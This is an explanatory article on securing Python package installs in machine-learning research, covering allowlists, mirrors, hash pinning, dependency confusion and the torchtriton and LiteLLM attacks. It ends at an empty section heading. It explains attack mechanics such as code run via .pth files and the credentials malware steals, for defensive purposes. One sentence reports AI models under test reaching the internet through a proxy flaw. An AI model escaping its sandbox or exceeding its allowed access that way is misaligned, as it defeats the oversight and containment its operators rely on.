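# Package allowlists, internal mirrors and hash pinning in machine-learning research

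## How Python packages reach a research machine, and how attackers use them

Package allowlists, internal mirrors and hash pinning let an organisation control which outside software its computers install. An allowlist lists the packages or versions that people may install, and the system refuses everything else. An internal mirror is the organisation's own server, which fetches packages from public sources, stores them and serves them to staff. Hash pinning means refusing any package file whose cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, differs from the one on record. Ordinary software companies use all three, but machine-learning research puts more strain on them because researchers routinely install unfamiliar libraries and unreleased builds, often on machines that can reach cloud accounts and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

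Most of this research runs on Python, and most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI is a public package index, a server that lists packages and their files for an installer to download. Any Python developer can publish packages there as well as download them, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day. PyPI's small security staff rely on outside researchers to scan uploaded packages and report malware, so a malicious package can be on the index for a while before anyone looks at it.

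### One install, step by step

The standard installer is pip; a newer one, uv, does the same job. When a researcher types `pip install somelib`, pip first works out what `somelib` refers to, since the command also accepts a web address, a Git repository, or a file or folder on disk, none of which requires looking the package up on an index. For a plain name, pip fetches the index's page for that name, collects the links to files on it, and reads each file's version from its filename, as pip's developers describe. Since pip 26.2, that page may be a saved copy. PyPI allows clients to reuse a copy for ten minutes, so a new release can stay invisible for that long, according to *Announcement* (2026) from the PyPA, the group that maintains pip. This delay is far too short to protect anyone from a malicious release.

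According to the pip manual, pip then chooses the newest version that meets the user's conditions, excluding pre-releases unless the user asks for them. If the user has set up several indexes, pip searches them all with no order of priority and picks the best match by version number. Whoever publishes the highest matching version number therefore controls what pip installs. pip leaves an already installed package as it is unless the user asks for an upgrade, so the exposure is greatest in fresh environments, which researchers create often.

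`somelib` will usually need other packages, and those need others in turn. A package installed only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency. pip cannot draw up the full list in advance, because it may have to download a package file to read what that package requires, and when two requirements clash it goes back and tries a different version. Installing one package can easily bring in dozens more that the researcher has never heard of.

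Package files come in two main forms. A wheel is pre-built, so pip unpacks it into a folder called `site-packages` and runs no build script. A source distribution must first be built on the installing machine. pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build requirements, and then runs a "build backend", a program chosen by the package's author that produces the package's metadata and finally a wheel. pip's *Build System Interface* describes these steps. The build requirements are also packages, and an author can even specify a Git address for them, so a source distribution involves more code than the package and its ordinary dependencies.

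pip's *Secure installs* states that pip does not check for tampering by default at any point in this sequence. PyPI sends a hash with each download link, and pip compares it with the file, but this only catches accidental damage, because an attacker who could replace the file on the server could also replace the hash.

### Three moments at which package code runs

A package's code can run before installation has finished. Building a source distribution runs the package author's build code with the researcher's own permissions. In older packages that code is in `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program that can read SSH keys (the files that log a user in to other machines). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that the temporary build environment keeps the build's libraries apart from the user's but doesn't limit which files the code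 reads or where it sends them. The handbook also cites a count that Christopher Ariza presented at the PyTexas conference in 2026, which found that 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still ship a `setup.py`. That count somewhat overstates the exposure, because many projects also publish a prebuilt wheel, which pip normally installs instead.

Some commands that sound harmless also run build code, because pip has to build a source distribution to find out what it depends on, as pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains. *Python Package Installation Attacks*, by the security company Veracode, demonstrates a package that writes a file to disk from its `setup.py`, and notes that `pip download` also executes such code, for source distributions anywhere in the dependency tree. The same must be true of a dry run, in which pip works out the set of packages without installing them, and of a version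 that pip builds during its search and then discards.

Attackers can also use a package to run code whenever Python starts. At startup, the interpreter loads a module called `site`, which reads every file ending in `.pth` in the `site-packages` folder. Most lines in these files only add folders to the places where Python looks for modules. But a line that begins with the word `import` runs as code, whether or not anyone uses the package, according to the manual page for Python's *site* module. Python then tries to import a module named `sitecustomize`, meant for system administrators, and a per-user counterpart named `usercustomize`. A package can supply a file with either name. Code planted in any of these files runs at the start of every training job and every one-line test in that environment until somebody deletes it.

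Python's developers have begun to narrow this opening. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed replacing the `import` lines with `.start` files, a new kind of file that names a function for Python to call at startup. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, introduced these files, and versions from 3.18 on will ignore the old lines. This closes the `.pth` opening, as the handbook says, but only for the `import` lines, because a malicious package can ship a `.start` file instead. The Python Steering Council accepted the proposal in its *PEP 829* notice and asked for an explicit acknowledgement that the wider threat of an installed package running code at startup is unchanged. The change benefits auditors, who will find a named function instead of an opaque string of code.

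Package code also runs on import, as users expect. When a program imports a package, Python executes the package's `__init__.py` file. In April 2026 two malicious releases of `lightning`, a framework for training PyTorch models, started a background thread from that file, and the import finished as usual. Leaving a suspicious package unimported gives only limited protection. In *Idea*, a discussion thread among Python's packaging developers, one participant points out that installers let any package overwrite files belonging to another. An obscure dependency that is never imported can therefore replace a widely used module.

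pip has an option, `--only-binary :all:`, that refuses source distributions. It closes the build-time opening and leaves startup and import as they were, because a wheel can carry a `.pth` file and its modules run on import like any others. Of the two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in March 2026, one used a `.pth` file and the other waited for an import; neither needed a build. The option is still worth having, since it stops code from running while pip is only working out what to install. It has a price, though, beyond the loss of packages that publish no wheel. Another participant in the thread argues that wheels with compiled code inside are the hardest kind for an ordinary user to inspect, and that building from audited source may be the only advice that gets at the root problem, even if few people could follow it.

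### What a research machine gives away

However the code starts, it can do whatever the researcher's account can do. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) lists what the LiteLLM malware searched for: SSH keys, Git credentials, Amazon and Microsoft cloud settings, Kubernetes and Docker configuration, tokens for a secrets store, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and the history files of several command shells, which tend to contain keys that people have pasted.

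Developers' machines in general hold these items. In a research group, Git credentials give access to unpublished code. Many groups schedule their training jobs on Kubernetes, so its configuration file can give an attacker access to the cluster. Cloud keys often cover the storage that holds checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). How much any one laptop or server exposes depends on the organisation's permissions. A machine with no standing credentials would expose far less, but researchers' machines are seldom free of them. Some also have AI command-line tools, which malware in the Nx packages for JavaScript used in August 2025 to search its victims' machines.

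Even a brief infection can do lasting harm, because malware can copy a few dozen small files in seconds. PyPI's staff can pull a bad release within hours, as they did with LiteLLM, but the copied keys keep working until their owners replace them. The owners must first learn of the theft and work out which keys were on the machine. PyPI's staff also describe a cycle in which malware collects publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use those tokens to put malware into more packages. In September 2025 a self-spreading program did this automatically on npm, the JavaScript package index, and got into more than 40 packages. A researcher who maintains even one small public library is therefore useful to such an attacker.

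### Four ways a bad package arrives

A hijacked release is a malicious new version of a genuine package. The attacker steals a maintainer's password or publishing token and uploads under the real name, so a researcher who types the correct package name still installs malicious code. PyPI's staff distinguish this from most of the malware they see, which arrives as new packages with no users. A popular package already has users, and pip installs the newest version by default, so the release reaches anyone who installs the package without fixing a version. Occasionally the attacker is an insider. The person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, had contributed helpfully for over two years before gaining maintainer access.

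Look-alike names rely on user mistakes. An attacker registers `reqeusts` and waits for people who meant `requests`. This takes little effort, and attackers do it in bulk. Trail of Bits' *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, a survey by a security firm, cites one campaign in 2023 that registered 900 such names imitating 40 popular PyPI packages. Attackers can also use names invented by coding assistants. An assistant suggests a plausible package that does not exist, and whoever registers that name first controls what the next person to follow the suggestion installs. Both tricks are easier with little-known libraries, because the researcher does not already know the correct name.

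Dependency confusion is an attack in which a public package is installed in place of a private one with the same name. Suppose a laboratory keeps `labutils` 1.4 on its own index and tells pip to search that index as well as PyPI. An attacker who learns the name publishes `labutils` 99.0 on PyPI. Because pip gives neither index priority, it installs 99.0, the higher version. pip's maintainers now warn that the option for adding a second index is unsafe for private packages. Alex Birsan, the security researcher who named the attack in 2021, found 35 organisations open to it, including Apple and Netflix. In 2022 someone used it against PyTorch's nightly builds (automatic daily builds of unreleased code) through a dependency called `torchtriton`.

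An attacker can compromise a project's build pipeline, the automated system that turns its source code into packages. The project then publishes the malware through its normal channel. This happened in late 2024 to Ultralytics, a computer-vision library with more than a million downloads a week. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained commands, and the project's automation ran those commands as part of a script. Trail of Bits considers such attacks rare compared with look-alike names and stolen credentials. They are harder to spot, though, because the malware doesn't appear in the public source code that a reviewer would read. One attack can also lead to another. The LiteLLM hijack seems to have begun with a compromised security scanner in that project's pipeline.

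### The controls and what each is aimed at

An internal mirror can be the only index that machines use, so that pip no longer chooses between public and private sources. A curated index is a mirror that implements an allowlist by serving only approved packages or versions. An allowlist normally comes with an approval queue, where researchers request packages or versions not yet on the list and wait for a decision. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in an environment, usually with hashes, so that later installs fetch the same files. A waiting period, which most tools call a cooldown, blocks any release that has not been public for a set time, often a few days. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced a package file.

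| Control | Hijacked release | Look-alike or invented name | Dependency confusion | Compromised build pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror as the only index | No | No | Yes, if private names never come from PyPI | No |
| Allowlist or curated index | Only if approval is by version | Yes | Yes, if each name has a fixed source | Only if approval is by version |
| Lockfile with hash pinning | If the lockfile is older than the attack | No | If the lockfile is older than the attack | If the lockfile is older than the attack |
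| Waiting period | If someone finds the malware in time | If someone finds the malware in time | If someone finds the malware in time | If someone finds the malware in time |
| Provenance attestation | If the release bypassed the usual build | No | No | No |

How well these controls work depends largely on the conditions in the table. If a researcher creates a lockfile on the day of an attack, it will record the malicious file's hash, and every machine in the group that uses the lockfile will install that file. An attestation for a malicious package from a compromised build pipeline can be accurate, since the project's real build process did produce the file. When Trail of Bits surveyed attestations in 2025, neither pip nor uv checked them automatically during installation, so they helped investigators after an attack but did not stop the install.

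## Internal indexes and mirrors

The protection an internal mirror gives depends on how it gets its files and what happens to them when something changes on PyPI. The three main arrangements are a full copy of PyPI, a proxy that fetches packages on request, and a curated index.

### How each kind gets its packages

The usual tool for making a full copy is bandersnatch, which the PyPA maintains. It reads PyPI's list of projects, looks up the files and hashes for each one, and downloads them into an ordinary folder that a web server can serve to pip. The operator runs it on a schedule, so a new package or release appears after the next run. *From bandersnatch*, written by the makers of the competing tool velodex, puts PyPI's size at 41.8 terabytes and the delay at up to about an hour. A full copy includes PyPI's malware, but it keeps working when PyPI is unreachable, which suits networks with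 no internet connection.

A proxy starts out empty. When someone first asks for `somelib`, the proxy fetches the package from PyPI, keeps a copy, and serves that copy to everyone who asks later. Two examples are devpi, an open-source server, and Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. A research group uses a tiny fraction of PyPI, so a proxy needs far less disk space than a full copy.

A proxy that follows PyPI's ten-minute limit on caching a project's file list will offer a hijacked release within about ten minutes of its upload. When the first researcher installs that release, the proxy stores a copy that it can serve to everyone else.

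In a curated index, a new package is unavailable until someone approves it (the section on approval queues covers who does this). The index can be very simple. In a 2017 mailing-list exchange, the developer Wayne Werner described downloading packages, building wheels from them, putting the wheels in cloud storage and configuring pip to install only from there. Coghlan (2017), in *The sad and insecure state of commercial private package indexes*, replied that the typical answer was to combine allowlists with stored files under the organisation's control. Werner's method also keeps build code off researchers' laptops, since it runs only on the machine that builds the wheels. A bandersnatch operator can get a similar result by giving the tool an allowlist, so that the mirror holds only the listed packages instead of a full copy.

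PyPI does not let anyone reuse a filename, so a change to an existing package normally means a new version. A full copy or a proxy passes that version on, while a curated index holds it back if people approve each version separately. But an old version can also gain extra files, even from a different owner. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), by Kamil Mankowski of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the example of `umap`. The original author had published only a source distribution and later deleted the project. Someone else then claimed the name and uploaded a different type of file with the same version number. If the new file is a wheel, pip will normally prefer it to the old source distribution. An index that approves "version 1.0" without recording which files that included would let the new owner's file through.

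### What stays after PyPI withdraws a package

PyPI has several ways of withdrawing software. A project's maintainer can "yank" a release, after which installers skip it unless the user asks for that exact version. PyPI's staff can quarantine a project, which stops installers from finding it while they investigate. Staff and owners can also remove a project from the index. Staff routinely block the name from reuse when they remove malware, but other people can claim the name of a project that its owner deleted.

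Attackers have reused the names of packages deleted from PyPI. DevClass' *PyPi repository vulnerable to deleted package hijack, say researchers* reported that the original owner of `pingdomv3` deleted it in 2024, and a new owner soon took the name and published a malicious version. The researchers who found the case had registered some other abandoned names with empty packages and recorded nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. A mirror that follows PyPI by name would treat the new owner's upload as an ordinary update.

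By default, full mirrors keep packages after PyPI removes them. The developers of bandersnatch intend this behaviour. According to the release notes on PyPI, version 1.9 in 2016 fixed a "misunderstood bug" that had made mirrors delete such packages even when their operators had not asked for deletion. Malware can therefore stay in a mirror after its removal from PyPI. In the bug report *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*, one operator described a mirror that copied the malicious package `tohoku-tus-iot-automation` on 6 March. By 7 March the mirror's logs showed that PyPI had removed it, but the package stayed in the mirror until 18 March, when staff came across it and deleted it by hand.

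A second operator, in *Packages are not automatically deleted + delete CLI bugs*, reported the same problem with several packages on a mirror that synchronised every 30 minutes. Cooper Lees, a bandersnatch maintainer, replied that proper deletion would need PyPI to publish better data about what has been removed. He added that bandersnatch leaves deleted versions out of the listings it generates, so pip will not find them and the files only take up disk space. That may not hold when PyPI removes a whole project, as it does with most malware, because bandersnatch may then have no new listing to write. Operators can clear such projects with a separate `verify` command. If deletion is switched on, the command treats a "not found" reply from PyPI as a removal and deletes the local copy. Checking a whole mirror this way is slow, so it is easy to put off.

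Public mirrors can keep malicious packages that PyPI has removed, and nobody formally notifies them of removals. In spring 2024, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PackageIntel*, compiled a list of known malicious packages and searched for them on five mirrors in China, finding 781 at Tsinghua University, 168 at Tencent, 53 at Douban, 9 at Beijing Foreign Studies University and 1 at Aliyun. By January 2025 the count had passed 2,000, according to the project's later page, IntelliRadar, and Tencent had told the researchers that it had cleaned up and resynchronised. The range from 1 to 781 suggests that much depends on how each operator runs its mirror. Some organisations copy their internal mirrors from a public mirror for speed, and so also copy any malicious packages its operator has failed to delete.

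Guo, Xu and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), examined download records for 861 malicious files and found that 72.34% continued to be downloaded long after their discovery. That figure overstates the number of victims because some downloads come from mirroring software and security researchers. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024), for example, describes searching 12 PyPI mirrors to recover malware that PyPI had already removed.

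If a proxy keeps refreshing its listings, a removed release soon drops out of them and nobody can install it by name. The proxy may still store the file, and anyone who has its direct address can fetch it. PyPI itself works the same way. Mankowski uploaded a package to PyPI's test site, generated a uv lockfile for a project that used it, and then deleted the package. An ordinary install by name failed. But `uv sync`, which installs from the lockfile, succeeded with caching turned off, because uv records each file's address and does not check the index again. The three other package managers in the test did check it. In the `umap` case, the author deleted the last legitimate version about two months before 1 January 2026, but it was downloaded more than 1,000 times after that date, mostly through `uv sync`.

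In a curated index, too, an approved file stays approved until someone withdraws the approval, so the operator needs a source of news about malware. No single source is complete. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that 2,100 of the malicious Python and JavaScript packages on their list were missing from Snyk's database, and 3,265 were missing from OSV, a public database of security problems.

Deleting everything that PyPI deletes would be a poor fix for a research group, because authors also remove harmless releases, and a stored copy may be the only way to rerun an old experiment. Coghlan counted this among the main reasons for keeping one's own files. Mankowski found that PyPI's public data does not reliably show whether and when a package was removed. An operator who wants to delete only malware therefore has to check the mirror against lists of known malware.

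### How installers choose between indexes

Many research environments use more than one package index. A laboratory may have private packages, and PyPI limits file sizes, so some builds for particular graphics processors (GPUs) are on their makers' own servers. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft proposal by an engineer at NVIDIA, lists these among the common reasons for adding an index. Most users who add one still want PyPI as a fallback.

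pip has no notion of a fallback, because it pools the files from every index before it chooses the best, as pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* describes. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, traces dependency confusion to this step. Each index has its own set of names, and two indexes can use one name for unrelated packages, but pip treats them all as a single list.

uv goes through the indexes in order, with PyPI last unless the user changes that, according to Astral's *Package indexes*, part of the manual that uv's makers publish. By default it stops at the first index that has the package name and considers only the versions there. Astral chose this behaviour to prevent dependency confusion. Users can relax it with one of two settings. Under `unsafe-first-match`, uv takes the first index that has a suitable version, so it moves on if an earlier index has the name but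 only in versions that don't fit. Under `unsafe-best-match`, uv pools the versions from all indexes and takes the best, which is close to what pip does.

The table shows how these rules apply to the earlier `labutils` example, where the internal index has the genuine version 1.4 and PyPI has the attacker's version 99.0. The user has configured both indexes, with the internal one first.

| Request | pip | uv, default | uv, `unsafe-first-match` | uv, `unsafe-best-match` |
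|---|---|---|---|---|
| `labutils`, any version | 99.0 (PyPI) | 1.4 (internal) | 1.4 (internal) | 99.0 (PyPI) |
| `labutils` 2.0 or later | 99.0 (PyPI) | Error | 99.0 (PyPI) | 99.0 (PyPI) |
| `labutils`, after someone deletes it from the internal index | 99.0 (PyPI) | 99.0 (PyPI) | 99.0 (PyPI) | 99.0 (PyPI) |

The last row shows a limit of uv's default. When an index returns a not-found response for a package, uv continues to the next index, and users cannot turn this off. Private package names must therefore stay on the internal index as long as any project depends on them.

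Index order has other drawbacks. Sarahan notes that if the first index falls behind PyPI, users get old versions without realising it. Stufft objects that the first index can override every name, so a package that a user has always taken from PyPI can change source when an earlier index adds the same name. The user gets no warning because the installer cannot detect the problem.

Stufft proposed that pip stop with an error whenever a name appeared on several indexes, unless the indexes carried matching declarations that it was the same project. The proposal was provisionally accepted on condition that PyPI, one other index and pip all implemented it. Not all of them did, and it was rejected after three years. Sarahan's proposal, which would let pip users opt in to index order, is still a draft, so pip users still have to protect themselves. Pipenv, another installer, no longer searches extra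 indexes for every package and makes users name the index for each package that comes from one.

The simplest protection is to configure only one index. Stufft advises anyone who runs a private index to copy into it the public projects that users need, keep public and private projects from merging, and have users point pip only there. Otherwise the server has to choose between public and private packages of the same name, as pip did. If it offers the highest version from either source, users will still get `labutils` 99.0. A safer rule is to consult PyPI only when there is no private package with that name. In the forum thread *Dependency notation including the index URL*, someone who had used devpi for more than five years recalled finding that a public project had taken one of their company's private names, with no ill effects. The user thought that discouraging staff from adding extra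 indexes might also have helped.

GitLab, a code-hosting platform with a built-in package index, forwards unauthenticated requests to PyPI, according to Astral. uv first tries an index without credentials, and because the forwarded request succeeds, it never looks for them. A researcher who requests `labutils` from the private index could therefore receive the public package of that name, even if the indexes are in the right order. Setting `authenticate = "always"` for the index prevents this.

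### How an old numpy leads people to the unsafe setting

PyTorch publishes many of its GPU builds on its own index, so machine-learning projects often add it to uv's list of indexes. That index also carries ordinary packages that PyTorch needs, sometimes in older versions. The guide *uv - How to install PyTorch* describes a project that needs `numpy` 2.4.4 or later, while PyTorch's index only has versions up to 2.4.3. uv finds `numpy` there, stops searching, and reports that it cannot meet the requirement, with a hint that a later index may have a suitable version.

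The guide's main answer is to set `unsafe-best-match` for the whole project, which it calls acceptable because PyTorch's index and PyPI are both trusted public sources. But PyPI accepts packages from anyone, and the torchtriton attack used this same pair of indexes. The setting also covers every other index in the project, including any private one added later. `numpy` is one of several such packages, since PyTorch's index also listed `requests`, `scipy`, `urllib3` and `transformers` in July 2026.

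The same guide gives a better solution further down. The user marks PyTorch's index as `explicit = true`, so uv uses it only for packages assigned to it by name, and then assigns `torch` and `torchvision` to it. `numpy` comes from PyPI as usual, which resolves the conflict. Nightly builds need some care, as the section on them explains more fully. If `torch` depends on a package that exists only on PyTorch's index, that package must be assigned too, or uv will look for it on PyPI, where an attacker may have registered the name.

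### The torchtriton incident

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux depended on `torchtriton`, PyTorch's own build of the Triton compiler for GPU code. PyTorch hosted the package on its nightly index but had not registered the name on PyPI. The published install command used `--extra-index-url`, which makes pip search the nightly index in addition to PyPI. Someone registered `torchtriton` on PyPI and uploaded a copy containing a malicious program.

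At about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December 2022, the PyTorch team learned of a malicious package on PyPI with the same name as torchtriton, a dependency of its nightly builds. It warned everyone who had installed the Linux nightly through pip since 25 December to uninstall it. Users of the stable releases were unaffected (PyTorch, 2022).

The program collected the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder, the network's name servers and all environment variables, which on research machines often include access keys. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the Git configuration, everything in the folder that holds SSH keys, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, skipping any file of about 100 kilobytes or more. It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Checkpoints would have been far too large to send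 this way, but the program could have sent the keys to the storage where they are kept.

The program ran only when something imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default, so the number of victims is hard to estimate. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports more than 3,000 downloads, while Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* reports 2,386. Both figures probably include automated downloads by mirrors, and some people who installed the package will never have imported it.

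The uploader claimed to be doing research. In the package's PyPI description, preserved in Safety's *Torchtriton*, the uploader wrote that it was not the real package and was there to discover dependency confusion. Security Affairs relayed a similar message from the people behind the domain that received the data. But the package copied SSH keys and home folders, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, because a short signal from the machine would have been enough to show that an install had gone wrong.

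PyTorch explained the attack by saying that "the PyPI index takes precedence", and Wiz repeated this. pip's documentation does not support the claim, and the blog post *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* correctly says that pip favours the highest version. PyTorch's remedy also shows that the claim is wrong. PyTorch renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered an empty placeholder, version 0.0.1, under that name on PyPI. If PyPI took precedence, pip would install the placeholder instead of the real package. pip installs the real package because its version number is higher.

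The version numbers only partly fit this explanation. Safety lists two malicious versions, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0, the second dated 30 December. Anaconda's *torchtriton* page shows that PyTorch's builds for conda, a different package manager, had numbers such as 2.0.0 followed by a code for the exact source revision. If the pip builds had the same numbers, 3.0.0 would outrank them but plain 2.0.0 would not, because Python's rules rank a version with such a suffix above the same version without one. PyTorch did not publish the version numbers involved or the condition that `torch` placed on its dependency, so it is unclear whether or how the attack worked before 30 December.

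Besides renaming the dependency, PyTorch withdrew the nightly packages that relied on the old name and asked PyPI's staff to delete the malicious version and transfer the name to PyTorch. In a later change, *Do not use `--extra-index-url` in testing wheels*, its developers stopped using the option in some of their tests. Registering placeholders is common practice, and NVIDIA does it for its GPU packages, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. Any name that a developer forgets to register remains unprotected.

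Attackers, or testers imitating them, still upload packages under plausible internal names. OSV's *MAL-2026-11425* (2026) records a package, `nvtorch-oot-nightly`, that appeared on PyPI in August 2026 and resembled an internal name at NVIDIA or PyTorch. Its version number was 99999.0.1, so pip would rank it above any genuine release. Its `setup.py` contacted an outside server during installation, so the uploader could see where it had been installed.

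### The mirror as a target

A mirror reduces risk but also concentrates it. Anyone who takes control of it can send altered packages, with matching hashes, to every machine that installs from it. Only machines that already have the correct hashes in an earlier lockfile would detect the change. A proxy is also often the only route out of an otherwise closed network. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in such a proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. JFrog has since fixed the flaw. A proxy therefore needs prompt security updates and close monitoring, like any other server on the edge of a network.

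A proxy that fetches from a private or paid index must store credentials for it, so a break-in can expose the upstream source as well. Each researcher's machine usually needs a password or token for the mirror too. Astral suggests putting these in environment variables, which keeps them out of shared project files, and uv never writes them to its lockfile. But the torchtriton malware uploaded every environment variable it found. A download-only token limits the damage, since a thief who can also upload to the internal index could plant packages that colleagues would trust.

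Outages matter more once everyone depends on one server. If a full copy of PyPI goes down, nobody can install anything, though the copy keeps working when PyPI itself is down. During a PyPI outage, a proxy can supply only the packages it has already stored, so a researcher who needs a new library has to wait.

The more dangerous outage happens when a machine has both the internal index and PyPI configured. If pip cannot reach one index, it prints a warning and continues with the others, as Sarahan describes. While the internal index is down, PyPI's `labutils` is the only candidate, so pip would install the attacker's package even if its version were only 0.1. Sarahan recommends that installers which rank indexes by trust stop with an error in this situation. By default, uv stops if an index refuses access, except for PyTorch's index, which sends a refusal when it lacks the package. An organisation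 can avoid the problem by running a second copy of its mirror and leaving PyPI out of the configuration.

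## Lockfiles and hash verification

An internal index determines which packages are available, but the installer still selects versions each time it runs, usually the newest. A lockfile records one selection, so later installations either fetch the same files or fail.

### How locking works

Like an ordinary installer, a locking tool reads the project's requirements, follows every transitive dependency and chooses one version of each package. It then records those versions and the SHA-256 hash of each file that an installer might need. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same result. At each installation, the installer downloads the file, recalculates its hash and compares it with the recorded one. pip does this before it unpacks or builds anything, so the build code in a substituted source distribution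 never runs.

In the format that pip reads, an entry looks like this:

```
somelib==1.2 \
    --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

The sample hash in pip's manual, which begins with `2cf24dba`, is the SHA-256 of the word `hello`. If a package file contained only that word and an attacker changed the first byte to make it `Hello`, the hash would begin with `185f8db3` and most of the later digits would differ too, so pip would stop with an error. Changing one byte in a two-gigabyte wheel has the same effect.

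A package with wheels for several platforms needs a hash for each file, and pip accepts any file that matches one of them. For a source distribution, the hash covers only the source, and the wheel that pip builds from it can differ between machines depending on what else is installed.

People use "pinned" to describe quite different kinds of environment. A version pin such as `litellm==1.80.0` fixes the version of one package and usually leaves its dependencies open. It also doesn't identify a particular file, as the new owner of `umap` showed by uploading a different file under an old version number. `pip freeze` lists the version of every installed package, including transitive dependencies, but gives no hashes, so PyPI warns developers that the output is not a lockfile. A proper lockfile includes both the full list and the hashes.

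| What the researcher has recorded | Malicious new release of a package the project names | Malicious new release of a transitive dependency | Different file under a recorded version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pins on the named packages | Blocked | Can get in | Can get in |
| `pip freeze` list | Blocked | Blocked | Can get in |
| Lockfile with hashes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The tool `pip-compile` can write a requirements file with hashes for pip, while uv, Poetry, PDM and Pipenv each have their own lockfile format. uv's file, `uv.lock`, also stores the URL of every package file. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common format for Python, `pylock.toml`, which Python's developers accepted in March 2025. One design goal, listed in slides on Cannon's site, snarky.ca, is that one tool can write the file and another can install from it without resolving dependencies. The file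 may record which packages depend on which, but the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* forbids installers from using that information, which is meant for auditors.

Support for `pylock.toml` files is still incomplete. According to InfoQ (2026), only uv could install from them until pip 26.1 added the ability in spring 2026. The PyPA labels pip's support experimental and says it may change or disappear. The files are also long. Willison (2026) locked two packages with the new `pip lock` command and got a 519-line file.

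### pip's all-or-nothing rule

A single `--hash` anywhere in a requirements file makes pip check hashes for the whole installation. Every package, including transitive dependencies, must then have a hash and be pinned to an exact version, a URL or a path. If pip finds a dependency that the file doesn't list, it stops. According to pip's manual, an attacker could otherwise put bad code into whichever package lacked a hash.

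The rule therefore works as a small allowlist for one environment. One participant in the forum thread *Constraints files with hashes* uses it only for this purpose. Nobody else can change the packages on that person's index, so the participant finds the hashes a nuisance but knows no other way to make pip refuse unlisted packages.

If a requirements file contains no hashes at all, pip does not turn on hash checking by itself. The option `--require-hashes` makes pip fail in that case. The blog post *Use “pip install” safely* recommends combining it with `--no-deps`, which stops pip from looking for further dependencies, and `--only-binary :all:`, which makes pip refuse source distributions. According to the post, some people will probably have to drop `--only-binary :all:`.

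`--require-hashes` prints the hashes of files that have none on record, and pip's manual suggests this as a convenient way to start a list. Anyone who copies them is trusting whatever the index served at that moment. Because pip fetches only the file it selects for the current machine, a colleague on a different platform may need other hashes. The older command `python setup.py install` can bypass these protections, since it downloads missing dependencies without any check.

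In research, the rule causes the most trouble when a project mixes released packages with code from a local folder or a Git repository, for which pip has no recorded hash to compare. It also caused trouble for the person who started the forum thread, who kept several applications in one repository, with loose requirements for each and a shared constraints file that fixed every version and hash. pip rejected this setup because the requirements had no exact versions. A pip maintainer replied that checking everything was the core idea of the mode, but admitted to not using hashes. Since pip 26.1, unpinned requirements can take their hashes from a constraints file.

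pip 26.2 went further with a switch called `--no-require-hashes`. With it, pip verifies the hashes it finds and lets everything else through. Suppose a requirements file lists 80 packages with hashes and a colleague's library from Git. If the library begins to need an 81st package, pip normally stops. With the switch, it fetches the newest version of that package from the index and installs it unchecked.

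Splitting the installation in two avoids this. The researcher first installs the 80 packages with hash checking on, then installs the local or Git code separately with `--no-deps`. The manual already recommends installing a project's own code this way. A new dependency then causes an import error, which is annoying but safe. Some PyTorch wheels fail hash checks for other reasons, which the section on nightly builds explains.

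### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file is the one somebody recorded, so hash verification catches a file that a compromised mirror has altered, or a new file under an old version number. It cannot show that the recorded file was safe. The malicious LiteLLM wheel of March 2026 listed its `.pth` file in its own manifest with a correct SHA-256 hash, according to *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), an account by FutureSearch, a company whose engineer was among the attack's victims.

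A second attack on LiteLLM, in October, shows the limit more clearly. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to May, when someone at the company committed a master key to a public repository and nobody revoked it. The October attacker used the key to steal GitHub tokens, including one with an owner's rights, then pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release under one engineer's identity and approved it under another's. The package was available on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. A lockfile created during that time could contain a valid hash of an official release that steals credentials.

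A hash is more useful once someone has examined the file it identifies. In response to the March attack, LiteLLM's staff compared the contents of earlier releases with the public source code, scanned them for signs of the malware and published the beginning of each file's hash. A researcher whose lockfile lists version 1.82.6 can confirm that the file is one LiteLLM audited by checking that its hash starts with `164a3ef3e19f309e`. Few projects publish this kind of information.

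### LiteLLM, March 2026: one day's difference

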